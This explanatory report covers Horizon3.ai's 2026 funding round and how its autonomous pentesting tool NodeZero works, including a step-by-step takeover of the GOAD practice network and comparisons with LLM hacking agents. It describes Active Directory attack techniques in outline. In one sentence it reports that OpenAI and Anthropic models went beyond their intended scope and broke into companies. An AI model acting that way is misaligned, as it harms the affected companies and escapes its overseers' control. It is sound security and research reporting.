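# Horizon3.ai's $250 million funding round and autonomous AI penetration testing

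## The August 2026 funding round and what penetration testing is

Horizon3.ai is a computer security company in San Francisco. Its product, NodeZero, is software that attacks customers' networks with their permission and records the routes it took to anything valuable, so that staff can close them before a real intruder finds them. An authorised attack like this is called a penetration test, or pentest. Specialists have long done pentests by hand. NodeZero's pentests are autonomous because the software chooses and carries out the steps without a person directing each one.

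On 3 August 2026 Horizon3.ai, which now also uses the name Horizon3, announced a Series E, the fifth of the lettered rounds in which young companies sell shares to venture investors. It raised $250 million at a valuation of more than $2 billion, roughly three times its $650 million valuation in the previous round. The announcement does not give a more precise valuation. Fenwick, the law firm that represented the company, published the same terms.

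### Who invested, and for what

The investment firm NightDragon and the venture capital firm New Enterprise Associates (NEA), both existing shareholders, led the round. NightDragon's founder, Dave DeWalt, previously ran the security companies FireEye and McAfee. The seven new investors were Acrew Capital, Blue Cloud Ventures, Demeter Group, PSG, Sapphire Ventures, EDBI of Singapore and the US defence contractor SAIC. Craft Ventures, Prosperity7 Ventures, Qualcomm Ventures, Ridge Ventures and SignalFire, which had invested before, also took part. EDBI and SAIC may bring more than money, since Horizon3.ai plans to open in Singapore and already sells to the US government.

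DeWalt and Morgan Kyauk, a managing director at NightDragon, joined the board, giving NightDragon two of the seven directors listed on Horizon3.ai's leadership page. NEA already had a seat, which its partner Lila Tretikov took when NEA led the previous round, according to the company's announcement, *Horizon3.ai Raises $100M to Cement Leadership in Autonomous Security*.

The company named three uses for the money but gave no amounts. Most of it will go to hiring in sales, marketing and the channel (the firms that resell the product), according to SiliconANGLE's *Horizon3.ai raises $250M at $2B-plus valuation for autonomous pentesting* (2026). Some will pay for expansion abroad, with first offices in Singapore and Australia and a larger presence in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The rest will go to product development, mainly software agents that fix the weaknesses NodeZero finds.

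Horizon3.ai has since made some progress on the last two. In October Horizon3.ai (2026) reported a regional headquarters in Amsterdam and more than 110 staff for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, up from eight in September 2024, though much of that hiring must have come before the new funding. In November it opened a research laboratory, led by Z. Berkay Celik of Purdue University, to work on systems that both find and close routes of attack.

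Days before the announcement, OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that their models had gone beyond their intended scope and broken into companies. The Next Web's *A startup that lets AI hack your own network just tripled* (2026) treats this coincidence as the real story. The timing probably explains the attention the round received better than it explains the price investors paid. Investors seldom settle a round of this size in a few days, and the wider fear of AI-assisted attacks was already months old.

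### The founders and their problem

Snehal Antani and Anthony Pillitiere started Horizon3.ai in 2019. Antani, the chief executive, had been an engineer at IBM, a chief information officer at the lender GE Capital, and chief technology officer of Splunk, whose software collects and searches computer logs. He then became the first chief technology officer of Joint Special Operations Command, part of the US military's special operations forces. Brady (2025), in *This cybersecurity company’s AI hacker can locate files on Nimitz-class aircraft carriers*, dates that post from 2018 to 2021, so it overlapped with the company's first two years. Pillitiere had been deputy chief technology officer at US Special Operations Command and now heads community engagement at Horizon3.ai.

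Antani traces the idea to GE Capital. In an interview for CyberWire's *Pentesting at the speed of thought* (2026), he describes getting a list of 100,000 vulnerabilities that a tool had flagged as mandatory fixes. His staff could not fix them all, and he was asking people to give up weekends for flaws that he knew no attacker could use. He also could not tell whether the defences he had bought were working. He could wait for a break-in to find out, or hire a consultant to test a sample of the network once a year. He wanted a "pentest Wednesday" for every "patch Tuesday", the day each month when Microsoft issues its fixes. His commander in the military later made the same demand more bluntly: "Don't tell me we're secure. Show me." The commander wanted to be shown again the next day and the next week, because the network kept changing.

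Antani says the obstacle was finding the right people. He needed programmers who were not criminals but could write exploits (code that takes advantage of a weakness) fit to run on a production network, the live systems an organisation depends on. He met them in the military, and several joined as they finished their service. This is the account of a founder with a product to sell, but its central complaint was an old one in the field and concerns the difference between two kinds of test.

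### Scans and pentests

A vulnerability scanner is the tool that produces lists like the one at GE Capital. It contacts each machine, works out which operating system and programs are running there, and compares them with a database of known flaws. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, published in 2008 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and still useful for the basic terms, describes the method and its limits. Scanning is quick and covers many machines, but it produces many false alarms, and the severity a scanner assigns may have little to do with the harm a flaw could cause in a particular setting. NIST gives the example of a file server that a scanner marks down for sending passwords unencrypted, even though the server is open to the public and uses no passwords.

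NIST defines a pentest as a test in which assessors mimic real attacks to find ways around the security of an application, system or network. They often use the tools that criminals use, against real systems and data. A pentest also differs from a vulnerability scan in its purpose. According to NHS Digital's *Data Security Standard 9*, guidance for the English health service, a scan produces a list of things to patch, whereas a pentest has a goal, such as getting into a shared folder or obtaining an account with higher privileges. A pentest usually includes a scan as an early step.

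Most of the value of a penetration test lies in finding weaknesses that are dangerous in combination. For example, a hypothetical wholesaler has 800 machines, all fully patched. Any employee can open a shared folder that contains an old script with a password written in it. The password belongs to a maintenance account with administrator rights on one file server. The files on that server are of no interest to an attacker, but its memory still holds the credential (a password, key or token that proves an identity to a system) of an IT employee who connected last week and forgot to log off. That employee is an administrator of Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions across a Windows network. Anyone who copies the credential can reset any password in the company and log in almost anywhere.

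The route from the folder to the administrator's account is an attack path, a chain of weaknesses that leads from a starting point to something valuable. A scanner would probably miss all of it, because the password is in an ordinary text file and the forgotten session isn't a defect in any product. The top entry on the scanner's list might be a severe flaw in a laboratory computer that has no connection to the rest of the network, and a team working down the list would start there. NIST warns that several low-risk weaknesses can add up to a high risk, and that a tool that grades each one separately leaves the assessor "falsely confident". Removing any one link breaks the chain, so once the wholesaler knows the path exists, it could break it with very little effort by deleting the script, reducing the maintenance account's rights, or forbidding administrators to log in to ordinary servers.

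Antani describes a customer with about 14,000 computers, all running Microsoft's Defender as their endpoint detection and response (EDR), software on each machine that detects and blocks suspicious activity. Someone had misconfigured Defender on one of them. NodeZero took over that machine, extracted credentials, and moved from computer to computer until it had administrator rights over the whole Windows domain. Antani does not name the customer, and nobody outside has confirmed the details. But the method of attack is ordinary, and the case shows why it matters how much of a network a test covers.

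### The human engagement

A conventional pentest is a consulting job, which NIST divides into four phases. In planning, before any testing begins, the testers and the client agree on rules and goals, and management signs its approval. In discovery, the testers collect machine names, addresses and software versions, and look for known weaknesses. They then attack, and the access they gain usually reveals new machines, so they return to discovery. Finally, they write a report on what they found and how to fix it.

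Lazarus (2026) reports in *Why Lightspeed and Wiz's Assaf Rappaport bet $37 million* that a traditional penetration test costs about $30,000 and takes two weeks. In the same article, Guru Chahal, an investor at Lightspeed Venture Partners, says companies buy one every six to 12 months. Chahal had just backed a start-up that wants to replace these tests, but official guidance recommends a similar frequency. NHS Digital advises testing at least annually. *Penetration testing*, the standard that the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) sets for its own software teams, requires a test before a system first goes live, every year after that, and whenever the architecture changes significantly.

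Skilled testers cannot cover a large network in two weeks, so they and the customer choose a part of it. Had a consultant picked 500 of Antani's 14,000 computers at random, the chance of including the faulty one would have been about 3.6%. Good testers do not pick at random, and one who followed stolen credentials from machine to machine might have reached the same computer that way, so the real odds were probably better, though still poor. Customers also limit how thoroughly testers examine the chosen part. A specialist quoted in ITPro's *What is penetration testing?* asks whether a second week is worth buying if the first is likely to turn up 80% of the issues, and the guide notes a move towards smaller, more frequent tests drawn from a pool of prepaid hours.

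Hiring more testers is hard. Gouw, Porter and colleagues write in *Investing in Horizon3* that the world has only tens of thousands of skilled testers, that most of them work for governments, and that training one takes most of a decade. They are partners at Acrew Capital explaining why they invested in the round, and they give no source for the numbers. They also quote Antani, who describes the yearly sample test as "like brushing one tooth once a year".

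### What changes when software can repeat the test

The largest change is in the cost of repeating a test. Hacktron, a competitor, lists NodeZero at $15 per asset for a single test, or from $50 per asset for a year of unlimited testing. An asset is a server, workstation, device, cloud resource or internet-facing service. A competitor's price list may be unreliable, and large customers tend to negotiate. At these prices, the invented wholesaler with its 800 machines would pay $12,000 for one test or $40,000 for the year. The yearly plan costs more than Lazarus's $30,000 consultant but less than four single NodeZero tests. If the wholesaler tested its whole network every week, each test would cost about $770.

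At that price, a company can test after every significant change to its network, and staff who have made a repair can rerun the attack the same day to see whether it still works. Repeated tests also show how long repairs take and which problems keep coming back, which a single report cannot do. Antani sorts prospective customers by asking how many pentests they would run a year if money were no object. He says those who answer one or two want to satisfy an auditor, and that the market is still very split between them and people who would test as often as possible.

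Ministry of Testing's *Penetration testing (Pen testing)* quotes Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which compares a pentest to a financial audit, where the finance team tracks the money day to day and outsiders occasionally check that its methods are sound. The NCSC therefore advises against using pentests as the main way of finding vulnerabilities. Horizon3.ai is in effect selling the opposite, a pentest for finding vulnerabilities day to day. The NCSC's advice makes good sense when each test takes a fortnight and costs $30,000, but much less when a repeat is nearly free. Independence still matters, because a tool that the security team configures and schedules for itself is a weaker check on that team than an outsider would be. The UKHSA standard encourages automated testing during development but still requires qualified, independent testers for the pentest itself.

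In January 2026, Antani thought people were still better than software at finding logic errors in custom-written programs and at testing industrial control systems, which are too varied and expensive for his company to buy and practise on. He said large language models (LLMs), AI models trained on text that can reason in language and call other tools, were already very good at spotting bugs in source code. People probably have less of an advantage now. By April, Lazarus reports, Anthropic's Mythos model had found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Human testers may also pick a lock or phone the help desk under a false name. NIST counts this as part of penetration testing, but a test of the network alone leaves it out.

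NIST cautions that a pentest can damage or disable systems, and that experienced testers can reduce this risk but not eliminate it. If each test had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing disruption, the risk would be easy to accept once a year, but weekly tests would raise it to about 5% over the year.

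## How NodeZero carries out a test

### Setting up a run

An internal pentest shows most of what NodeZero can do. It starts inside the network, as if an attacker had already got in, on one machine supplied by the customer. According to *NodeZero Host Information*, two processors, 8 GB of memory and 20 GB of disk space are enough. The machine also needs Docker, a program that runs software in self-contained packages called containers, and a connection to Horizon3.ai's systems in Amazon's cloud.

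The customer sets the scope of the test in Horizon3.ai's web portal, mainly by choosing which network addresses to include and exclude. A customer can include every private address it has, according to *Internal Pentesting with NodeZero*. The customer can also enter its name and web domains, and NodeZero will gather public information that might help an attacker. Other settings control how aggressive the test is and which kinds of attack it may use. NodeZero does not need a password to begin.

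To launch the test, someone signs in to the machine and runs a script copied from the portal. A background program called the Runner can do this instead, as Horizon3.ai explains in *Automate Deployment Using a NodeZero Runner*. With a Runner, a customer can schedule tests to run weekly, as the company recommends, without anyone having to start them.

For each test, Horizon3.ai sets up a separate, temporary cloud environment for the software that plans the attack. The container inside the customer's network takes its instructions from this environment. When the test ends, the container shuts down and Horizon3.ai destroys the cloud environment, according to Risky Business' *Horizon3*, a product profile based on an interview with the company. Customers therefore have little to maintain between tests.

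The drawback is that details of a customer's weaknesses leave its network. *Safety and Impact*, part of Horizon3.ai's product documentation, states that the company keeps a cleaned version of the results for the customer and may keep raw logs for up to five days. In a review published by the research firm Gartner, one customer complained that storing sensitive data outside the customer's control causes compliance problems.

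### From the first scan to the report

NodeZero begins by contacting the addresses in scope. It checks each machine for open ports (numbered channels for network connections) and works out which operating system and programs the machine is running. It also picks out important systems such as databases and domain controllers, the servers that run Active Directory.

A vulnerability scanner gathers much the same information but stops at a list of known flaws. NodeZero puts the information into an attack graph, a map of machines, accounts and weaknesses whose links are the steps an attacker could take. It chooses a step, tries it, adds the result to the graph and chooses again. In simplified form:

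```
facts = scope + starting position
repeat:
    observe   find machines, services and accounts now within reach
    plan      compare the possible next steps in the graph; choose one
    act       run the attack code for that step
    record    save the result and any proof; add new access to facts
until no promising step is left
report the attack paths, most serious consequences first
```

NodeZero chooses each step based on which services it has found and how often each attack has succeeded, Risky Business reports. If one attack usually works against a certain kind of database and another rarely does, NodeZero would normally try the reliable one first.

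The invented wholesaler from the previous section shows why the loop matters. On an early pass, NodeZero would read the old script in the shared folder and find the password, which adds a link to the graph for each machine that might accept it. NodeZero tries those machines and gets into the file server. There it can copy credentials out of memory, sometimes after installing a remote access tool, a small program that lets it run commands on the machine. The IT employee's credential then gives it control of Active Directory. Nobody could have scripted this sequence in advance, because each step depends on what the previous step found.

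Horizon3.ai publishes some attack paths from real tests, without naming the customers. In one, NodeZero exploited Log4Shell, a well-known flaw in widely used logging software, and found an Amazon Web Services (AWS) access key that let it into the customer's cloud systems. In another, it intercepted communication between two machines, captured credentials, and obtained a domain administrator's account with access to sensitive data. The company says many of NodeZero's attack paths involve no published software flaw, which is plausible because the wholesaler's path didn't involve one either.

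The factsheet *NodeZero Offensive Security Platform* (2025) says NodeZero delivers results within hours, but tests of large networks can take longer. In a Horizon3.ai case study, *IT Services Company achieves exploit-driven prioritization and broader coverage*, a test of 3,644 machines took 2.75 days.

The customer can watch the attack as it happens. Afterwards it gets a diagram of each attack path, the steps NodeZero took, proof that each exploit worked, and instructions for fixing the weaknesses. NodeZero ranks the weaknesses by what it managed to do with them on this particular network. For the wholesaler, the script with the password would be near the top, and the flaw in the isolated laboratory computer would probably be near the bottom. But if NodeZero fails to exploit a flaw that a more capable attacker could use, it may rank that flaw too low.

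### Which kind of AI does what

Horizon3.ai says in *AI in Horizon3* that NodeZero plans by reasoning over the graph and uses conventional machine learning to classify captured files and pick out those worth reading. It performs the attacks with deterministic code, which does the same thing every time it gets the same input. The company says its engineers test that code before customers use it.

LLMs do the work that involves reading and writing. They search the selected files for passwords, personal data and financial records. They also use names, job titles and access rights to judge which accounts and machines are valuable, and NodeZero then tests those more deeply. A computer named PAYROLL-DB, for instance, would probably deserve more effort than one named PRINTER-07. If a run stalls, an LLM suggests what to try next. LLMs also answer the customer's questions during a test and write a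 summary for executives afterwards.

Horizon3.ai uses existing LLMs, such as Claude, Llama or Mistral, rather than building its own. It prompts them with facts from the graph and can switch models as better ones appear. According to the company's monthly *Release Notes*, the LLM features that target valuable accounts and read files more closely date from October 2025. NodeZero was already choosing its own attacks by then, so its autonomy does not depend on these features.

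It is less clear how NodeZero learns from one test to the next. Each attack on a production system yields training data that improves the algorithms, according to SiliconANGLE's *Horizon3.ai secures $100M to expand partner reach and federal adoption* (2025). But in *Safety and Impact*, the company states that it does not train models on customer data, except for a customer that asks for its own model. Both statements can be true if Horizon3.ai mainly accumulates records of which attacks worked against which products. For example, a record that an attack succeeds against a certain database product 60% of the time can improve NodeZero's planning without containing any customer's files. The question matters commercially because the company regards its attack data as the asset that rivals would find hardest to copy.

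### Whether generative AI creates or runs the attacks

In *AI in Horizon3*, the company also makes a stronger promise, that NodeZero "never uses GenAI to create or execute exploits". GenAI (generative AI) here means LLMs. By July 2026 Horizon3.ai was advertising NodeZero as the "World's Best AI Hacker". This doesn't contradict the promise, because planning over a graph is a form of AI much older than LLMs. To support the word "best", the company cites the hundreds of thousands of tests it has run, which are evidence of experience but don't compare NodeZero with anyone else.

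The promise seems accurate for network tests. An LLM can influence which account NodeZero pursues and can propose an attack when the software is stuck, but the code that runs comes from a tested catalogue. This restriction is useful because a mistaken LLM might waste time or send NodeZero after the wrong machine, but it could not write a new program and run it on a customer's server.

AI does contribute at an earlier stage, when Horizon3.ai's researchers look for new flaws. In *Horizon3.ai Joins Anthropic's Project Glasswing to Help Defend Critical Infrastructure*, the company says its AI-assisted research found a serious flaw in a widely used message broker, a program that passes data between other programs, and that its researchers have begun using Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In April 2026 NodeZero gained a test for a message broker called Apache ActiveMQ, which probably targets the same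 flaw. If so, AI helped find a weakness that NodeZero now exploits. That would still fit the promise, as long as engineers wrote and tested the exploit or at least checked it before release.

The promise is much harder to reconcile with NodeZero's tests of web applications, meaning websites and online services that an organisation has built for itself. Horizon3.ai launched these tests on 31 July 2026 and said in the announcement, *Horizon3's NodeZero AI Hacker Extends Production-Safe Autonomous Pentesting to Web Applications* (2026), that they used "the same production safe engine" as its other tests. According to *Safety and Impact*, the new tests also use AI agents to explore the application and log in to it. In every test, including tests of production systems, further components named Extended Agents study how the application responds, decide what to investigate next, and design new requests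 to send to it.

In web testing, the request is often the whole exploit. Suppose a customer of the wholesaler's online shop can see an invoice at a web address ending in 1041. If changing the number to 1042 brings up somebody else's invoice, the shop has a security flaw that an attacker can exploit with just the altered address. An AI agent that designs such a request has created an exploit in the ordinary sense, so "never" is no longer accurate for the whole product.

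In web tests, the agents work under restrictions. The customer's rules limit which parts of the application they may touch and which types of request they may send. A model rates the risk of each action, and deterministic code then allows or blocks it. Network tests are protected differently, because engineers have tried out the attack beforehand. In a web test, the software has to assess requests that may be new, and it relies partly on a model to do so.

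Horizon3.ai warns that the agents' exploration can also make findings vary from run to run. If a flaw appears in one week's web test and is missing from the next, the customer may have fixed it, or the agents may have looked elsewhere. To find out which, someone has to repeat the original attack.

### Kinds of test

*Tests and Assessments* describes most of the tests Horizon3.ai offers. The company added the web application test and a new test of Microsoft's Azure cloud in August, according to that month's detailed release notes, *2026.08* (2026). The tests differ mainly in where the attack begins.

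| Test | Starting point | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | A machine inside the customer's network | Computers, accounts and data, plus any cloud systems reachable from them |
| External | Horizon3.ai's cloud | Systems that the customer exposes to the internet |
| AWS | A privileged role in the customer's AWS account | Vulnerabilities and faulty settings in that account |
| Azure Cloud | Access that an intruder is assumed to have gained already | Azure resources and the virtual machines running on them |
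| Kubernetes | Inside a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that runs containers | The cluster's vulnerabilities and security controls |
| Web application | The internet, or a machine on the private network | Custom websites and the interfaces that other programs use to reach them |

A test's starting point limits what a customer can conclude from it. An internal test of the wholesaler would reveal the path to the administrator's account, but it would not show whether an outsider could get into the network. An external test might find no way in and leave the wholesaler unaware of how much damage one dishonest employee could do. Horizon3.ai also sells narrower checks. One looks for weak, reused or leaked passwords in Active Directory, and another shows which systems are visible from a given part of the network.

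Horizon3.ai's *WebApp Pentest* describes a separate sequence for testing web applications. The customer provides the application's address and, ideally, logins for two roles, such as an ordinary user and an administrator. NodeZero operates a web browser, clicking links and filling in forms until it has mapped the application. It then logs in and tries altered values in every input the application accepts, including web addresses, form fields and cookies. With two logins, it can check whether one user can reach the other's data. It exploits the flaws it finds and uses any new access to continue into the rest of the network.

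Horizon3.ai reports that nearly all these tests finish within 24 hours. A customer can first run a free, passive version that only maps the application. This is worth doing because NodeZero can't test pages it doesn't reach, and it has trouble with sites that lack ordinary buttons and links or that have sophisticated defences against bots.

### Coverage and blind spots

Horizon3.ai argues that its tests cover far more of a network than people can. It has said that human testers sample 2 to 3% of a network, but *Internal Pentesting with NodeZero* puts the share at less than 1%, without giving a source. The case study of the IT services company suggests a much higher share, since human testers covered about 600 machines there, or about 16% of NodeZero's 3,644.

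This customer is unnamed and may not be typical. *The Typical Assessment Approach*, which appears to be Horizon3.ai's own account of the same comparison, describes a client that had outsourced its IT and wanted to check that it was getting what it paid for. Still, the case suggests why no single percentage can be right for every organisation. A team that can test 600 machines would cover three quarters of the wholesaler's network but only about 4% of the 14,000 computers in Antani's example from the previous section. So the claim that people test a tiny share is believable for very large organisations and probably wrong for many small ones.

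The number of machines in a test is also a poor measure of how well NodeZero examined each one. In another review that Gartner published, a customer reported that NodeZero's list of open ports sometimes differed considerably from that of masscan, a free scanning tool. Without knowing NodeZero's exact method, the customer could not tell which list was correct. If NodeZero misses an open port, it may also miss every attack path through that port.

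NodeZero's fixed catalogue makes its network attacks predictable but also limits them. It can use only the software exploits that Horizon3.ai has added, and the company adds them a few at a time. In August 2026 the new ones covered flaws in the data tool Metabase, the programming platform GitLab, and Ivanti Endpoint Manager, which companies use to manage their computers. The Ivanti flaw has an identifier from 2024. The company can be much faster when it learns of flaws early, and in January 2025 it had tests ready for four other Ivanti flaws before they became public. But customers cannot assume that NodeZero will try every known flaw, and the catalogue will not include flaws that nobody at Horizon3.ai knows about. This matters less for attacks that use stolen passwords or careless settings, since a reused password works regardless of the product.

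Horizon3.ai's *What NodeZero Tests* lists what the product covers in web applications. NodeZero looks for many of the classic flaws, such as forms that let an attacker slip commands into a database, and for faulty access controls like the one in the invoice example. It does not yet test for race conditions, in which two requests sent at almost the same moment produce a result that neither should, or check whether an attacker can take over a server by uploading a malicious file. Horizon3.ai expects to add both tests.

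Horizon3.ai is less careful in its marketing about business logic, the rules that an application is supposed to enforce. For example, the wholesaler's shop might let a customer buy goods at a discount and return them for the full price. Each request would be valid and no access control would fail, but the customer could take money from the company. Horizon3.ai says in its documentation that it does not currently cover business-logic flaws in general and tests only whether users can do things their role forbids. Yet its factsheet *NodeZero WebApp* (2026) lists business logic among the things it tests, and it advertises the detection of such flaws in a press release, *Horizon3 and Pax8 Expand Partnership to Bring Autonomous Security Testing to MSPs*. The Extended Agents may well find some of these flaws, but a customer might expect much more from the advertising. A company whose main worry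 is fraud through its own website should still hire a person to look for such flaws.

In the launch announcement, Horizon3.ai also claimed to cover the OWASP Top 10, a widely used list of the main categories of security risk in web applications. But the company explains in its documentation that six of the ten categories cannot be fully assessed from outside an application, because that would require source code, design documents or access to internal systems. NodeZero's other tests produce some findings in four of those six.

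The factsheet also gives a false-positive rate of less than 8% for more than 500 flaws that NodeZero reported during trials. At 500 findings, fewer than 40 would be false. This would be a good result for an automated tool, though it also shows that a finding with "proof" attached can be wrong. The rate doesn't measure how many real flaws NodeZero missed. Measuring that requires an application whose flaws are already known.

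For NodeZero's phishing test, the customer first obtains passwords through a phishing campaign, in which fake messages trick employees into giving them away. NodeZero then uses those passwords in an internal pentest to show how far an intruder could get. It does not try to deceive anyone itself. The test measures the damage successful phishing could do, but the customer has to learn from the campaign how many employees fall for it. None of the tests Horizon3.ai lists involves phone calls or physical entry, so a customer worried about either still needs human testers.

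## A measured example: the Game of Active Directory

Horizon3.ai has published an almost minute-by-minute account of one internal test. In August 2025 the company ran NodeZero against the Game of Active Directory (GOAD), a practice network that the security firm Orange Cyberdefense built with deliberate weaknesses. NodeZero took over every machine in 14 minutes and 25 seconds. Because human testers train on GOAD and researchers try out AI agents on it, NodeZero's result can be roughly compared with those of other attackers.

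### The practice network

GOAD has five Windows servers, most of them named after places in *Game of Thrones*. They belong to three Active Directory domains, each a group of accounts and machines with its own domain controller. NORTH is a child domain of SEVENKINGDOMS, and the two form a forest, a set of domains under common top-level administrators. ESSOS is a separate forest, but a trust between the two forests lets users from one reach some resources in the other.

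GOAD also imitates employees' network traffic, because some attacks depend on intercepting it (Happe and Cito, *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, 2025). Happe and Cito preferred GOAD to simpler benchmarks partly because too many wrong password guesses can lock an account, as in a real company. Other researchers have used it too. *PentestJudge* (2025), for example, describes a study of how AI agents behave during a pentest, in which an agent attacked GOAD.

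*How to Run NodeZero® vs. GOAD* (Sunkavally, 2025), a guide on Horizon3.ai's website, explains how the company made the network harder to attack than the standard version. Every server had the latest patches, which ruled out the well-known software flaws that testers often try first. The servers ran in Amazon's cloud, which does not support some older network protocols that let an attacker impersonate other machines. Horizon3.ai also turned on Microsoft Defender on the one server where GOAD normally leaves it off. NodeZero received a range of network addresses and no password.

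Another adjustment, restarting the domain controller, made the attack easier. GOAD is supposed to include a fault that lets anyone list the accounts in NORTH without logging in, but after installation the fault is missing until users restart the domain controller, as the guide instructs. The restart only restores the network its designers intended, but NodeZero's first successful step used this fault, and the attack would probably have taken longer without it.

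### Fourteen minutes, step by step

*NodeZero® vs. GOAD* (Sunkavally, 2025) describes the full run. NodeZero spent the first few minutes mapping the network and trying quick attacks, which failed because of the harder setup. It then downloaded the list of NORTH's accounts. The description field of one account contained the password of a user named samwell.tarly. NodeZero logged in as that user and began two lines of attack at once.

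The first began in a shared folder, where NodeZero found a script containing the password of jeor.mormont, an administrator of the server Castelblack. NodeZero took over Castelblack after 5 minutes and 37 seconds. It then installed a remote access tool, searched the server for credentials, and found robb.stark's password hash in memory. A hash is a scrambled form of a password that Windows often accepts in its place. This user was an administrator of NORTH's domain controller, so NodeZero controlled the whole domain after 8 minutes and 17 seconds. The chain is almost the same as the one at the invented wholesaler.

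NodeZero took SEVENKINGDOMS 64 seconds later. Active Directory uses encrypted tickets to prove who a user is, and each domain protects its tickets with the secret key of one account. NodeZero copied NORTH's key and forged a ticket that gave its holder administrator rights across the forest. It used the ticket to log in to the SEVENKINGDOMS domain controller at 9:21.

Meanwhile, the second attack had reached ESSOS. Part of the normal login check was turned off for a user named missandei, so NodeZero could obtain data derived from the user's password and guess the password on a separate computer, where wrong guesses could not lock the account. The guessing took a couple of minutes. NodeZero then found faulty settings in the service that issues digital certificates, which can stand in for passwords. It obtained a certificate in the name of a domain administrator and took over ESSOS at 13:45.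 It took over the last server, Braavos, at 14:25.

| Time reached | What NodeZero gained | Weakness | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 5:37 | First login | Account list open to anyone; password in a description field | Block anonymous queries; search descriptions for passwords and change any that turn up |
| 5:37 | Castelblack, the first server | Password in a shared script, for an account with administrator rights | Remove and change the password; take away rights the account does not need |
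| 8:17 | NORTH domain | A powerful user's credential in an ordinary server's memory | Keep such users off ordinary servers; set EDR to block credential theft |
| 9:21 | SEVENKINGDOMS domain | Control of one domain gives a route to the rest of its forest | Protect every domain in a forest as strictly as the most important one |
| 13:45 | ESSOS domain | Part of a login check turned off; misconfigured certificate service | Restore the check, or at least set a very strong password; audit the certificate service |
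| 14:25 | Braavos, the last server | No new weakness: a domain administrator can log in to it | The remedies for ESSOS |

None of these remedies is a software patch, and fixing one weakness might not have been enough. Deleting samwell.tarly's password from the description field would have removed the starting point of both attacks, but Sunkavally notes that NodeZero could also have used the list of accounts to try common passwords or to look for more users with the setting that exposed missandei. GOAD has many overlapping attack routes, so someone defending a similar network would need to make several repairs and test again after each.

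### Fifty times faster than a person

Horizon3.ai announced the result in *Horizon3’s NodeZero® Becomes First AI to Fully Solve Game of Active Directory* (2025) and said that NodeZero was 50 times faster than an expert. The company puts the expert's time at 12 to 16 hours. It used the lower end of that range, since 12 hours is 50 times NodeZero's 14.4 minutes and 16 hours would be about 67 times.

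The human estimate is much less certain. Neither the announcement nor the company's web page *NodeZero Solves GOAD* gives a source for it or describes a timed trial with human testers. The figure isn't absurd. Happe and Cito write that certification exams on practice networks give candidates between eight hours and a week, though those are time limits rather than measurements, and the exams use other networks. A tester who had read a public walkthrough of GOAD might finish much sooner than one new to the network.

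It is also unclear what the expert's 12 to 16 hours covers. NodeZero took 14 minutes to gain control of every server and domain, but that doesn't mean it had found every weakness. Sunkavally's guide recommends letting NodeZero run for at least two hours so that it has time for slower attacks, such as trying common passwords. If the expert's time includes such a search, it is fairer to compare it with the two hours, which would make NodeZero six to eight times faster.

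Even so, NodeZero was almost certainly faster than a person would have been. An expert who already knew the network and needed only two hours to take it over would still have taken about eight times as long. However, the company reports only one run, so how much NodeZero's time varies is unknown.

### AI agents on the same network

The claim to be first is easier to believe because the LLM agents that researchers had tried on GOAD by then did much worse. In February 2025 Happe and Cito published tests of a prototype called cochise, which used two OpenAI models, o1 to plan the attack and choose each task, and GPT-4o to write the commands. Cochise had a list of likely usernames but no passwords. It took over at least one user account in each of six two-hour runs, and five different accounts in all. More than a third of its commands were invalid, and an average run cost about $23.

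Cochise found some of the same planted faults as NodeZero. It read the script containing jeor.mormont's password, and in at least one run it cracked missandei's. It also suggested passwords that fit the *Game of Thrones* theme, such as "BreakerOfChains2022" for Daenerys Targaryen. But it never used a stolen password hash to log in to another machine, the method NodeZero used to take its first domain.

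Horizon3.ai's announcement compared NodeZero with LLMs tested in a separate Carnegie Mellon University study, where the models reached less than 30% of the states in the attack graphs. This comparison is weak because that study used different networks. Anthropic, describing what is probably the same research, reports that all the models achieved at least partial success in a simulation of the Equifax data breach once they had a suitable toolkit.

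In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) investigated why agents struggled. They ran five existing agents, including cochise, on GOAD, and none compromised more than two of the five servers. Agents lost track of passwords they had found earlier, or spent too long on an attack that wasn't working. The researchers then built their own agent, PentestGPT v2, which estimates how difficult each route will be and stores its discoveries in a database outside the model. It compromised four servers, and a typical run lasted 186 minutes and cost $28.50.

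The researchers also added the parts of PentestGPT v2 one at a time. Better tools alone made no difference on GOAD, but adding the planner let the system compromise one more server, and adding the database let it compromise another. NodeZero's attack graph does both jobs, which may be why it could take over the whole network when LLM agents could not.

LLM agents have since caught up in what they can take over, though not in speed. netidee's *LLM Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, April 2026) reports that a newer version of cochise using Google's Gemini 3 Flash reliably took over one or two of the three domains for less than two euros. *Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026) describes a version with only 630 lines of code, so much of the improvement probably came from better models.

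The newest results, from October 2026, are in *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (Dos Santos, 2026), which tested nine LLMs with NeuroSploit, a program that gives a model specialised instructions for each kind of attack and checks its findings. NeuroSploit took over all three domains with every model. The median time ranged from 118 minutes with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to 182 minutes with Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6, and the models cost between $72 and $125 per test. The software around a model still matters, because three Claude models working without NeuroSploit covered only 21 to 54% of the types of attack that GOAD allows.

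These agents started with a working login for samwell.tarly, the account whose password NodeZero had to find. There is also reason to be careful with the exact figures, because Dos Santos developed NeuroSploit and the paper places the Winterfell server in SEVENKINGDOMS, while Sunkavally places it in NORTH, as do Happe and Cito. But the main result is believable, since a much cheaper model could already take over one or two domains in April.

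NodeZero's 2025 run was still about eight times faster than the best of these, probably because NodeZero runs attack code that engineers have already written, while an LLM agent has to compose each command and read the output before choosing the next. This advantage matters little to most customers. A company that tests its network every week will hardly care whether a test takes 14 minutes or two hours, as long as it finds the same weaknesses and does no damage.

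### How much carries over to a company's network

GOAD is public, and its documentation maps many of the routes through it, so anyone building a tool can study the planted faults and make sure the tool handles them. Happe and Cito had a related worry, that LLMs might have read about GOAD in training. They looked for cases where cochise used a password before finding it, and saw none. NodeZero's run passes the same check, since each credential came from an earlier step. NodeZero was therefore probably not following a stored solution, but Horizon3.ai's engineers could still have practised on GOAD and improved whatever failed.

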